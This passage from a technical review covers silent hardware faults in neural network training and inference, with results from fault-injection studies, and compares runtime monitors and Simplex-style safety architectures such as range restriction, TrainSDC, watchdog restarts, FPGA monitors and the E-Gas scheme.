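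A fault that corrupted up to 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but perplexity began to worsen at about 5%. The effect also varied widely between models, which an average doesn't show. When the fault was active in every step with FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, close to the normal 28.54, but one in twenty models had a perplexity of 192 or more. Some models with normal perplexity still did worse than fault-free ones on two tests of language understanding.

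The damage an error does also depends on where it enters the computation. GPUs that train a model together average their proposed changes to the weights, which dilutes an error in one GPU's proposed changes. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in earlier calculations, which are not averaged first, did more damage.

Xia and colleagues found that the most visible errors are not always the most harmful. While training two small language models, they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the steps. Some errors caused a large jump in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, but later steps mostly repaired the damage. Errors in the numbers that determine how strongly each word influences the others caused only a small jump, but the runs with these errors ended furthest from normal.

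The experiments also gave conflicting results about which faults cause lasting damage. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues found lasting damage almost only from faults in the backward pass, but the other two groups also found it from faults in the forward pass. The three groups injected different errors into different models, so it's hard to tell which result would hold for a large model on a defective GPU.

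Researchers who use real faulty machines don't have to invent an error pattern. Amazon researchers used faulty machines from a production environment in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). According to Altenbernd and colleagues, they found that corruption could steer a model towards different weights without any warning, and that it sometimes made the loss jump during further training of existing models. A follow-up, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, found that the harm depended strongly on how stable the training already was. But researchers cannot choose where or when a fault occurs in a real machine, so they have difficulty separating its effect from everything else.

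### Different results from healthy machines

A model can also give different results on two devices when neither is faulty. Different chips, compilers and numerical libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. A driver update can have the same effect if it makes the library choose a different routine.

A tiny numerical difference can change a language model's whole answer. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should always give the same text. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in rounding can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may have little in common with what it would otherwise have produced.

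*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) turns this into a measurement. If yₜᴬ is the token at position *t* on GPU A and yₜᴮ the token at the same position on GPU B, the two texts part at

*d* = min { *t* : yₜᴬ ≠ yₜᴮ }

The study then counts the share of problems for which the text differs between GPU types. It ignores everything after position *d*, because beyond that point it would be comparing two different texts.

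*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the text that six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters produce when only the number format changes, from bfloat16 to FP16. The two formats produced different text on 64 to 70% of programming tasks, and in most of the models the median first difference came after 34 to 50 tokens. When both runs used 32-bit arithmetic, the texts were always identical, so the differences came from numerical precision and not from the method of choosing tokens.

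Other parts of the software have similar effects. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that a model's text output changes with the inference backend, the program that loads and runs the model. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which results differed with the processor instructions, the algorithm a GPU used for a common image operation, and the number and type of GPUs. Results also differed with the number of requests a GPU processed together, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is.

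These differences make hardware faults harder to recognise. Zheng and colleagues trained a model with the same settings on several network layouts. The layout affects the order in which the machines add up their results, and this alone changed the loss. Switching from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. An engineer who looks only at the loss may be unable to tell a defective GPU from a change in the layout or number of GPUs.

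Differences between healthy devices matter less for a model's overall quality. Meta trained tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, the training loss differed by no more than 0.3%. A model can give different answers to the same question on two devices and still perform about equally well on average.

Engineers can remove many of these differences by fixing the order of every calculation and every exchange between machines. Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%. Healthy GPUs of the same type then produce identical results, so any discrepancy indicates a fault. Without a fixed order, engineers comparing GPUs have to tolerate small differences. One of the defective GPUs at ByteDance produced errors of less than 0.001, which could easily be mistaken for rounding.

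Exact agreement still doesn't show whether the fault is in the hardware. Lei and colleagues had an alarm that seemed to indicate a defective chip, but the cause was a bug in the training software, which had written data outside its own area of memory. Zheng and colleagues describe the reverse case, where a defective GPU miscounted the tokens it had to distribute. The program later crashed at a correct line of code, with a message that two tables had incompatible sizes. They write that engineers in such cases often search the software for days or weeks before they suspect the chip.

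## Do monitors that watch the model notice hardware faults?

Most neural network monitors are meant to catch mistakes that the network makes on healthy hardware, such as misreading an unfamiliar scene. Whether they also detect a hardware fault depends largely on where in the computation they read values. A fault after that point doesn't affect those values, and a monitor can detect an earlier fault only if the fault makes them abnormal in the way the monitor checks for.

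### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes a common substitute, checking whether a new image resembles the training images. If the image is far from all of them, the network has to extrapolate and its answer is less reliable.

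The detector checks the image before the network processes it, so it can catch a fault in the camera, the driver or the memory that holds the image if the fault makes the image look strange. It would probably catch a band of random pixels, but not an old image that a faulty driver delivers again. It also can't catch a chip's miscalculation while the network processes a normal image. For example, if an error in the tenth layer turns "pedestrian" into "empty road", the detector has already correctly passed the image.

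Cheng and colleagues also describe monitors that track the network's predictions over time and raise an alarm when the mix of predicted classes changes. A single bit flip alters at most a few predictions, too few to change the mix. A lasting defect that pushes many images towards the same class would eventually change it, but so would driving from a city onto a motorway, so the alarm alone can't identify a hardware fault.

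### Checks on internal values

An activation is the number that a neuron passes to the next layer. One monitor in the survey records which neurons are on and which are off for each training image. In operation, it rejects any decision made with a combination it has not recorded.

This monitor reads values from inside the network, so it can catch errors from the layers before that point. But it records each activation only as on or off, so if a flipped exponent bit turns an activation of 0.5 into 32,768, the neuron still counts as on. The on/off pattern changes only if the error also switches other neurons in the monitored layer. A monitor that records the usual size of activations retains more information. Altenbernd and colleagues mention Dr. DNA, a 2024 system that looks for unusual distributions of activations as a sign of silent data corruption.

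Such checks need access to the inside of the network, which many companies don't have. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries. Four said they could observe only the model's inputs and outputs. One of them said the supplier didn't want to reveal the details. The same person said that cars have little computing power to spare, so a monitor must use very little of it or run on a separate device.

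### Limiting the range of activations

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a method designed specifically for hardware faults. It builds on the observation that neural networks tolerate small errors. An error that changes the answer is usually large where it begins, so reducing it there is often enough to prevent the change.

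The first step is to run the healthy network on a sample of its training data, in their case 20%, and record the lowest and highest value that each activation layer produces. The second step is to insert an operation after each of these layers that replaces any value *x* with

min(max(*x*, lowest), highest)

The third step extends the limits to operations that only select, average or rearrange the layer's values, because without a fault their results can't exceed the layer's limit. Suppose a layer has a limit of 10 and a later one has a limit of 1,000. Between them, a fault in an operation that selects the largest value turns a 2 into 1,026. If the program checked only the two layers, it would reduce the faulty value to 1,000. If it also applied the limit of 10 to the selection, it would reduce the value to 10.

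A value of ten is still wrong, but the network can often tolerate it. In one experiment, a fault changed a car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the angle was 156.91°.

A program could instead raise an alarm and repeat the calculation, but a car may not have time. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car must process each image within 33 milliseconds. They also cite an object detector that takes 25.5 milliseconds, so running it twice would take 51. Clipping added only about 0.5% to the arithmetic. But a network that only clips can keep running on a defective chip without anyone knowing, while an alarm would alert the operator that the chip may need replacing.

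Chen and colleagues tested limits on the values in six image classifiers and two steering networks by flipping one random bit per run, 3,000 to 5,000 times for each network. With the limits, the share of flips that led to a wrong answer fell from 14.92% to 0.44% in the classifiers. It fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in one steering network, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to that network's last operation, an arctangent, which can turn a small error into a large change of angle. The limits did not reduce the accuracy of any of the networks when there were no faults. In one classifier, normal values exceeded the limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases.

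Ranger doesn't correct errors that stay within its limits. If a layer's values normally lie between 0 and 10, it does nothing when a fault turns a 2 into a 9. The last layer is especially vulnerable because its values are the scores of the possible answers. If "stop sign" scores 8.1 and "yield sign" 7.9, a fault that raises the "yield sign" score to 8.3 changes the answer, although 8.3 is a normal score. Chen and colleagues confirmed that limits don't help in the last layer, left it out of their fault injection, and suggested computing it twice.

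Real defects may produce more of these errors than the experiment did. Chen and colleagues assumed that only one bit flips at a time and that the control logic has no faults. But control-logic faults caused most of the zeros in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues. Zero is a normal activation in most networks, so a range limit can't catch an erroneous one. The drop to 0.44% therefore probably overstates the protection on a defective GPU.

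*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that Ranger made no difference in models that compute with 8-bit integers, because these models already clip each layer's values to almost the same range as Ranger does.

Researchers have since adapted range limits to language models. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes a scheme that divides the possible values into ranges and records each value's range in the spare GPU memory bits normally reserved for error correction. If flipped bits move a value into another range, the record no longer matches. The scheme deliberately ignores errors within a range, which leaves more of the spare bits for large errors. A single flip at a critical position noticeably harmed an unprotected Llama model with about a billion weights. With the scheme, the model still worked well when one bit in a million was wrong,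 or about 16,000 flipped bits across a billion 16-bit weights. Like ordinary ECC, the scheme presumably can't detect a calculation result that was already wrong when it was written to memory.

*ReaLM* (2025) instead uses checksums to detect arithmetic errors in language models. It covers only momentary errors, on the grounds that permanent faults are fairly easy to detect. But ByteDance found defective GPUs that failed only rarely, which suggests that permanent faults can be hard to detect.

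### Plausibility checks on outputs

A check on the output runs after the rest of the computation, so it may catch a fault from any earlier stage. For a steering network, engineers can limit the angle and how fast it may change. A limit on the rate would catch the jump from 156.58° to −46.47°, because no driver turns the wheel 203° in the 33 milliseconds between two images. A similar rule could flag an output in which a pedestrian who was visible in the last ten images vanishes in the next.

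Smaller errors are harder to tell from normal behaviour. A fault that adds 5° to the steering angle may look like the start of a bend. If a lasting defect adds the same 5° to the angle computed from every image, the angle jumps only once, when the defect appears, and a check for sudden changes won't detect the defect after that.

Text has fewer such rules, so a filter can catch gibberish but will usually miss a fluent answer that is wrong.

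### An alarm on the size of weight changes

During training, a monitor can also read the loss and the gradient, which is the proposed change to the weights that the backward pass computes. Training programs commonly track the gradient's overall size, called its norm. In the smallest model that Altenbernd and colleagues trained, the norm was usually about 2. Faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

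Most training programs already limit the damage by scaling down any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold τ. They multiply the gradient by τ divided by its norm. If the norm is infinite, this factor is zero, so the program discards the whole gradient, including the work of every healthy GPU. The weights keep moving in the direction of earlier steps, and training continues without an error message.

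A large gradient can also occur in healthy training, so the researchers based their alarm on how much the weights actually change. Let *R*ₜ be the typical size of the changes in step *t*, measured in the group of weights where it is largest. The program raises an alarm if

|*R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√Δ*G*ₜ)

Here μ is the average of the left-hand side early in training, Δ*G*ₜ is the increase in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. An infinite or undefined norm also triggers an alarm. After an alarm, the program repeats the step with the same data. If the result differs, the first attempt was probably corrupt.

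To test the alarm, the researchers trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps each. They again flipped bits in the inputs to matrix-multiply instructions, this time about once every 100 steps and for up to five steps. The final losses were:

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults with alarm and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
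| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The increase of about 0.1 set the models back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The alarm prevented this and slowed training by about 1%. With a higher α, the alarm catches more faults, but training also repeats more healthy steps. Altenbernd and colleagues graph this trade-off but don't state a detection rate for their chosen value of 0.05. That value produced no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

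The test favoured the method because the faults hit the two matrix multiplications where they did the most damage, and because the researchers switched the faults off while the program repeated a step. A GPU that makes the same error every time could give the same wrong result again, and the program would treat the match as evidence that there was no fault. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the results to differ because the GPU may assign the repeated work to different circuits, but it won't always do so.

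The formula also can't trigger an alarm when the gradient norm doesn't rise, however much the weights change, because Δ*G*ₜ is then zero and the threshold becomes infinite. Faults that replace numbers with zeros, like those in the GPU simulation, would often make the norm smaller.

### TrainSDC

Xia and colleagues designed TrainSDC to treat errors that persist differently from those that fade. In the forward pass, the most persistent errors arise in the queries and keys, two sets of numbers that the model compares to determine how much influence each word has. A later operation converts the results into weights that add up to 1, which hides even a large error from monitors that look for unusually large numbers. The model still gives weight to the wrong words and learns from the result.

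TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the two results. It checks the rest of the forward pass with less computation, by measuring in four layers how much each GPU's numbers grow or shrink and comparing this with the median of the other GPUs. The GPUs all have the same weights, so these measurements should be similar even though each GPU processes different text. If either check raises an alarm, the program repeats the step.

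For the backward pass, TrainSDC makes errors less harmful instead of detecting them. Gradients are often so small that their upper exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of those bits can make a gradient enormously larger. TrainSDC multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵, which turns more of these bits into 1, and divides by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. A flip is then more likely to shrink a gradient, which does little damage.

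The researchers trained two models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, from random weights on six GPUs. In each run they injected 813 faults over 814 steps, far more than any real machine would produce. The two checks detected the following shares of the forward-pass faults:

| Numbers corrupted per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |
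| All faults | 71% | 63% |

TrainSDC missed 797 of 2,418 faults. None of the missed faults were in the queries and keys, but 29% were in the next calculations, which compare the queries with the keys and turn the results into attention weights. Corrupting more numbers there did not make the faults easier to detect.

The missed faults did little harm in the end. The comparison below shows how much the perplexity of Llama 3.2-1B rose above that of a fault-free run, with different protections:

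| Protection | Slowdown | 10 numbers per fault | 100,000 numbers per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | training failed |
| Alarm on jumps in the loss | about 0% | 4.03 | 27.6 |
| Alarm on infinity or NaN | about 0% | 4.04 | 28.6 |
| Method of Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The two simplest alarms did almost nothing against small faults. Watching the loss, which an engineer would try first, lowered the damage by only 0.01. TrainSDC did far better, but it slowed the other model, Qwen, by 6.76%.

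Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 12% for the earlier method, while its inventors measured 1%. One possible reason is that Xia's team processed 48 pieces of text per step instead of 512. The check takes roughly the same time in every step, so it adds a larger percentage to shorter steps.

With 10 corrupted numbers per fault, TrainSDC's gradient scaling alone reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07. Its double computation alone reduced the rise only to 4.00, and its comparison between GPUs alone to 3.37. Most of the protection against small faults therefore came from gradient scaling, which does not detect faults. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, no single part of TrainSDC was enough.

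All these faults were momentary, and none occurred while a step was being repeated. A lasting defect could corrupt both copies of the queries and keys in the same way, so their fingerprints would match. This limitation matters in practice because all 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues reported from ByteDance were reproducible on the same GPU. The comparison with other GPUs should work better for lasting defects, because the other GPUs don't share them.

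### What false alarms cost

Hardware faults are so rare that even an accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a training job has one fault in two weeks and each step takes 10 seconds, so the job runs about 121,000 steps in that time. If the monitor wrongly flags one healthy step in 10,000, it raises about 12 false alarms. Repeating those steps takes only two minutes, but if engineers stopped the job for an hour after each alarm to test the machines, they would lose half a day.

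TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. At that rate, it would raise about 74 in two weeks, and training would lose 12 minutes to them. Because this estimate rests on a single alarm, the true two-week count could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 400.

The false-alarm rate must also apply to the whole job. If each of 10,000 GPUs had its own monitor, and each monitor raised a false alarm once every 10,000 steps on average, there would be an average of one false alarm per step, and the program would repeat most steps. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest running the check after the GPUs have combined their results. This gives one decision per step but no longer shows which GPU is faulty.

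The monitor's constant 1 per cent overhead adds 3.4 hours to two weeks of training. Altenbernd and colleagues estimate that each of their faults set training back by 30 to 40 steps, which is five to seven minutes at 10 seconds per step. By this calculation, one momentary fault every two weeks wouldn't justify the monitor. The reason to run it is that a GPU with a lasting defect can corrupt thousands of steps before engineers find it.

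### How to score a monitor

A detection rate doesn't show how much safer a monitor makes a system. TrainSDC missed more than half of the smallest forward-pass faults, but the finished model was almost unaffected, whereas in another system a single missed fault could cause an accident.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three scores based on consequences. Let *S* measure how safe the outcome is and *M* how well the system does its job, both averaged over the situations it may meet:

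Safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

Residual hazard = *S*(perfect model) − *S*(with monitor)

Availability cost = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard that the model causes without a monitor. For Ranger's six classifiers, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the safety gain is 0.1492 − 0.0044 = 0.1448 per injected fault and the residual hazard is 0.0044. The availability cost is practically zero, because accuracy didn't fall. To compare these scores with other hazards, engineers would have to multiply them by how often such faults occur.

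Other monitors can reduce availability more. One practitioner whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed complained that the system made fewer correct detections when each detection had to pass a second check. If doing nothing is safe, a monitor that rejects everything leaves no residual hazard, but it also makes the system useless.

In practice, Guerin and colleagues estimate the scores from inputs with known correct answers. Such a test covers the model's mistakes on fault-free hardware, but it includes hardware faults only if the testers inject them. Guerin and colleagues also warn that the scores hold only for the model and conditions tested.

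Evaluations with injected faults, such as those of Ranger, *RangeGuard* and the two training methods, test protections designed for hardware faults. The evidence for ordinary monitors is much weaker. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report tests in live operation. The review sorts what these monitors check into 15 properties, none of which is silent hardware error. The closest is operational performance, which covers delays, error rates and the health of the infrastructure.

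Testing an ordinary monitor against hardware faults would require little new equipment. Engineers could rerun the usual test inputs while injecting the kinds of errors Tung and colleagues recorded, including zeros and regularly spaced wrong values, and compare the three scores from both runs.

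## Does the monitor survive a fault in the machine it runs on?

The original Simplex designs ran the complex function, the monitor and the backup function on one processor under one operating system. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) points out that this protects a machine only against errors in the complex function's own program. The monitor can reject a dangerous command or replace a missing one, but if the operating system freezes, the monitor and the backup function freeze too. A driver can do similar harm without crashing anything, for example by keeping the processor busy until the monitor misses its deadline.

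A bug in the camera driver could crash the operating system just after the robot arm's network has sent the elbow motor a harmless 2-ampere command. Many motor controllers hold the last command until a new one arrives, so the arm would keep pushing, and no program on the robot's computer could stop it.

A fault can also leave the monitor running but wrong, like the flipped bit that raised its limit from 5 amperes to 20. A stopped monitor is easier to detect, because other hardware can react when an expected signal fails to arrive.

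Engineers have four main remedies. They can give the monitor its own partition of the chip, restart the whole computer when something hangs, move the monitor to a second chip, or leave the monitor where it is and use a second chip to test the processor.

### Partitions on one chip

A hypervisor can divide a chip's processor cores, memory and devices into partitions, each with its own operating system. A crash in one partition should leave the others running. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two machines this way.

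The first balances a pendulum upright at the end of a rotating arm. A neural network computes the motor voltage under Linux, on three of the chip's cores. The monitor and the backup function run in a separate partition on a fourth core, under a small real-time operating system designed to run each task on schedule. Only this partition can access the sensors and the motor. It sends the pendulum's state to the Linux partition and receives the network's command in return.

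Every 2 milliseconds the monitor makes two checks. It looks for a fresh command, so it notices if Linux has frozen or fallen behind. It also computes an instability index from the pendulum's state *x*, which consists of two angles and their rates of change:

*V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*

The matrix *P* describes a region of states from which the backup function can bring the pendulum back upright. Inside this region, *V* is less than 1. The monitor switches to the backup function when the pendulum leaves the region and returns control to the network once *V* falls below 0.1. The gap between the two values prevents the controllers from alternating rapidly.

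In the experiment, a push made the network drive the pendulum towards falling, and the backup function recovered it. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict *V* one step ahead, but Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because computing time was limited. They argue that the region is a cautious estimate, and no single command carried the pendulum beyond recovery in their experiments. The timing was also tight, with the longest of 10,000 measured round trips through Linux and the network taking 3.98 milliseconds against a control period of 4 milliseconds.

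The second machine is a small rover that drives along a corridor. A lidar measures distances with laser light ten times a second. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover. These limits kept the rover from hitting a wall that it approached at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attacker in the network's partition. The rover still reached the end of the corridor because the monitor slowed it near the walls.

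The rover has less protection at its sides because the corridor is only about two metres wide, and larger safety distances would have caused many unnecessary stops. Nesti and colleagues justify the smaller distances by noting that the network's last operation limits its output to 1 metre per second. But the monitor is supposed not to trust the network, and a flipped bit after that last operation could produce a higher speed.

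All these tests disturbed the surroundings or the network's output, so they are good evidence for the monitor. They are weak evidence for the isolation between the partitions, because none of them crashed Linux or put a fault into the chip. Three of the seven authors also hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

Both machines still depend on the hypervisor, the chip and the sensors working correctly, and Nesti and colleagues exclude sensor faults from their study. The rover's trusted base is larger than the pendulum's. Its monitor also runs under Linux, though with fewer services and no internet access, and uses ready-made drivers from the makers of the lidar and the motors. It relies on ROS 2, a common software package for robots, which the researchers say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A bug in any of this software could stop the monitor.

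Jagtap and colleagues doubt that most commercial chips can isolate their cores from each other, because the cores share too much hardware. A fault on a core with the highest privileges could change the power and clock settings of the whole chip. A hypervisor can withhold these privileges from the Linux partition, but it can't protect either partition from a defect in the power or clock circuits.

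### Restarting the whole computer

Jagtap and colleagues accept that the monitor may stop, and they use a hardware watchdog to restart it. In every control cycle, the complex function proposes a command, the monitor stores its decision with the cycle number, and the backup function computes its own command. A short program then compares the stored number with the current cycle number. If they match, the program sends the chosen command to the motors and resets the watchdog.

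If the number is old, the monitor hasn't run in time, and the program doesn't reset the watchdog timer. The timer then runs out and restarts the computer, which loads a fresh copy of all its software from read-only memory. The same happens if the operating system has frozen, because the short program doesn't run either.

No program controls the machine during the restart, and the motors keep following the last command. Before the monitor approves a command, it therefore checks what would happen if that command stayed in force through a restart. Let *S* be the set of states that break no rule, and *I* a smaller set from which the backup function can keep the machine safe. Let *c* be the length of a control cycle, *r* the restart time, and *x*(*t*) the machine's state after following the command for time *t*. The monitor approves the command only if

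*x*(*c*) ∈ *I*

*x*(*c* + *r*) ∈ *I*

*x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for every *t* from 0 to *c* + *r*

The first condition ensures that the backup function can take over in the next cycle if no fault occurs. The second ensures that it can take over after the restart if a fault occurs. The third rules out a command that would break a limit in the meantime, even if the machine returned to a safe state by the end. The backup function's own commands must meet the same conditions.

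Suppose a heater at full power raises a tank's temperature by 2°C per second, and the limit is 100°C. The control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and a restart takes 5 seconds. If a fault occurs just after the monitor approves full power, the heater stays on for 5.1 seconds and adds 10.2°C. The monitor can therefore approve full power only while the tank is below 89.8°C. With a 60-second restart, the heater would add 120.2°C, so the tank would have to start below −20.2°C, and the monitor could not safely approve full power for a tank at room temperature.

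The monitor could still approve a weaker setting. At half power, the temperature rises by 1°C per second, and a 60-second restart adds 60.1°C, so heating is safe up to 39.9°C. A slow restart therefore makes the machine less useful even before a fault occurs.

Jagtap and colleagues therefore shortened the restart. Their board normally took seconds to start its control core. They changed the start-up program to initialise only the necessary parts first, which cut this to less than 250 milliseconds. With a control cycle of 50 milliseconds, the machine has to survive 300 milliseconds without a new command.

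They tried this on a simulated pendulum and on a tabletop model helicopter with two rotors, which must not hit the surface below. Their calculation for the helicopter checked its state only at the end of a cycle and the end of a restart. To cover the time in between, they roughly halved a combined limit on its elevation and pitch angles, from 0.3 to 0.14.

The researchers then injected seven kinds of fault. Three affected only the control program, for example by making it command full voltage in the wrong direction, and the monitor handled these without a restart. The other four required a restart. In one, an extra program occupied the connection to the motors for so long that no command could get out before the cycle ended. In another, the operating system froze. The design kept the machines safe in all seven cases, whereas by the researchers' comparison the original Simplex would have withstood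 only the first three.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Jagtap and colleagues assume that the hardware is reliable and that software faults can stop the monitor and the backup function but cannot change their logic or output. The motors must hold their last command during the restart. After starting, the computer must also run without another system-level fault for at least as long as a restart takes, so that the backup function can act once. If the same bug crashed the computer at every start, the motors would hold their last command indefinitely.

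The first two assumptions exclude many hardware faults. If a flipped bit raises the monitor's limit to 20 amperes, the monitor keeps running on time, so the watchdog timer never expires. Jagtap and colleagues mention that their design could also restart the computer at regular intervals. This would reload the correct limit and restrict how long a flipped bit could do harm, but it would not help with a defective circuit that gives the same wrong result after every restart.

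The helicopter experiment relied on another trusted part that the restart didn't affect, a separate Linux computer. This computer exchanged sensor readings and motor voltages with the board, using a driver written for the purpose. A fault in the computer could have sent a wrong voltage to the rotors regardless of the monitor's output.

In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) describe a related design that restarts the computer quickly enough to rerun interrupted programs before their deadlines. They keep a small memory and an external clock running during the restart so that the computer can work out which tasks it had finished. They also assume that faults do not alter sensor readings.

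Even an instantaneous restart delays tasks, because the computer has to repeat unfinished work. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks. If their time unit is a millisecond, the first task needs 1 millisecond of processor time every 3 milliseconds, the second needs 2 every 8, and the third needs 4 every 22. Tasks that recur more often go first. Without a fault, the third task finishes after 12 milliseconds. If an instantaneous restart occurs just before the tenth millisecond, all three tasks have to start again, and the third misses its deadline at 22 milliseconds. Engineers therefore have to reserve processor time for a repeat that will almost never happen.

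### A second chip for the monitor

System-Level Simplex runs the monitor and the backup function on a separate chip. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* to protect machines from faults in the operating system and the microprocessor as well as in the control program. They applied it to a pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. The fault-injection tests used the pendulum and covered errors in the control software and the operating system, so the case that the monitor survives a microprocessor fault rests more on the separation of the chips than on those tests.

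The second chip in these designs is an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. It can run the monitor directly as a circuit, without an operating system. The monitor is also small enough to verify. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) used model checking, an automated search through the states a design can reach, to help develop and verify the monitor's decision logic, and then generated the circuit description from that logic.

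A second chip also means the safety calculation doesn't have to allow for restart time, because the backup function keeps working while the main computer is down. In the heater example, the second chip can switch the heater off in the next cycle. If the temperature stops rising as soon as the heater is off, the monitor can approve full power up to 99.8°C instead of 89.8°C, even if the main computer takes a minute to restart.

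In *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012), the second chip, an FPGA, monitors a pendulum and also measures how long the main computer takes to run its control program. The computer sends a message when the program starts, another when it ends, and more while the computer is idle. The program normally takes between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. The FPGA allows 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds, to leave room for message delays, and switches to the backup function if the time falls outside this range.

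The timing check was meant to detect malicious code, which the researchers imitated by adding short loops to the control program. Even the shortest loop pushed the program's timing outside the permitted range, and the FPGA can detect such a change within 5.7 microseconds. When the main computer applied full voltage in the worst direction, monitoring only the pendulum took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the fault. The timing check should also detect a computer that has frozen or skipped part of its program.

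It wouldn't notice a circuit that multiplies incorrectly at its usual speed. The FPGA would then intervene only when the pendulum came close to falling, as in an ordinary Simplex design.

The narrow range was possible because the control program was short and had few branches. Mohan and colleagues also disabled interrupts, which are signals from devices that make the processor pause its current work, and switched off a neighbouring core. Even so, a few normal runs took much longer because other devices were using the same connection, and the monitor would presumably have treated those runs as intrusions. A neural network on a graphics processor would be harder to monitor this way. Nesti and colleagues point out that these processors shorten the average response time but make it highly variable, so the permitted range would have to be much wider.

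S3A assumes the FPGA can be fully trusted. Mohan and colleagues want engineers to block its reconfiguration while the system runs, or to build the monitor as a fixed circuit. They argue that the FPGA is easier to secure than the main computer because it only has to keep the machine safe and rarely needs an update.

### The E-Gas scheme

The car industry uses a cheaper arrangement for engines with an electronic accelerator, in which no cable connects the pedal to the throttle. German carmakers agreed on this arrangement as a common scheme called E-Gas, which keeps the monitor on the main processor and uses a second, much simpler chip to test that processor.

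E-Gas has three levels. The first controls the engine. The second, the monitor, calculates how much torque the driver's pedal position allows and compares this with an estimate of the torque the engine is producing. Both levels run on the main processor, so a defective circuit could corrupt the monitor as well as the engine control. The third level guards against this.

At regular intervals, the second chip sends the main processor a number that selects a set of test inputs. The main processor runs the monitor's calculations on them and returns the result, which the second chip compares with the correct result it has stored. For example, the correct result might be 80 newton metres for a pedal pressed down by 30% and an engine speed of 2,000 revolutions per minute. If a defective circuit makes the processor return 112, the second chip counts an error. It also counts an error if the result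 arrives too early or too late.

After several errors, the second chip cuts off the output stage, the circuit that supplies current to the throttle motor. A spring then moves the throttle to a nearly closed position. The main processor cannot override this, so the protection works even if that processor has failed completely. The main processor can test the second chip by giving a wrong answer on purpose and checking that the chip counts the error.

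An ordinary watchdog shows only that the processor is still running. A program stuck in a loop might keep resetting the watchdog, and so might a processor that miscalculates. If the watchdog instead sends changing questions, the processor has to calculate correctly to produce the right answer.

A test question exposes a defect only if its inputs trigger that defect. A few dozen fixed questions could easily miss faults like those in the ByteDance GPUs that failed rarely or only for certain inputs. They would also miss a bit that flips once between two questions and does no lasting damage, so E-Gas adds memory tests and relies on the engine reacting slowly to a single wrong value.

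The second chip in E-Gas can cut the throttle but cannot otherwise control the engine, and it receives no signal showing how far the driver has pressed the pedal. Cutting the throttle is enough because a car with little engine power can still brake and steer. An aircraft that depends on its computer to stay stable would need a second chip that can fly it.

### When one event disables both parts

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two separate chips gives the probability that both fail together only if the failures are independent. In that case, if each chip fails once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the machine needs it), both would fail together once in 100 million.

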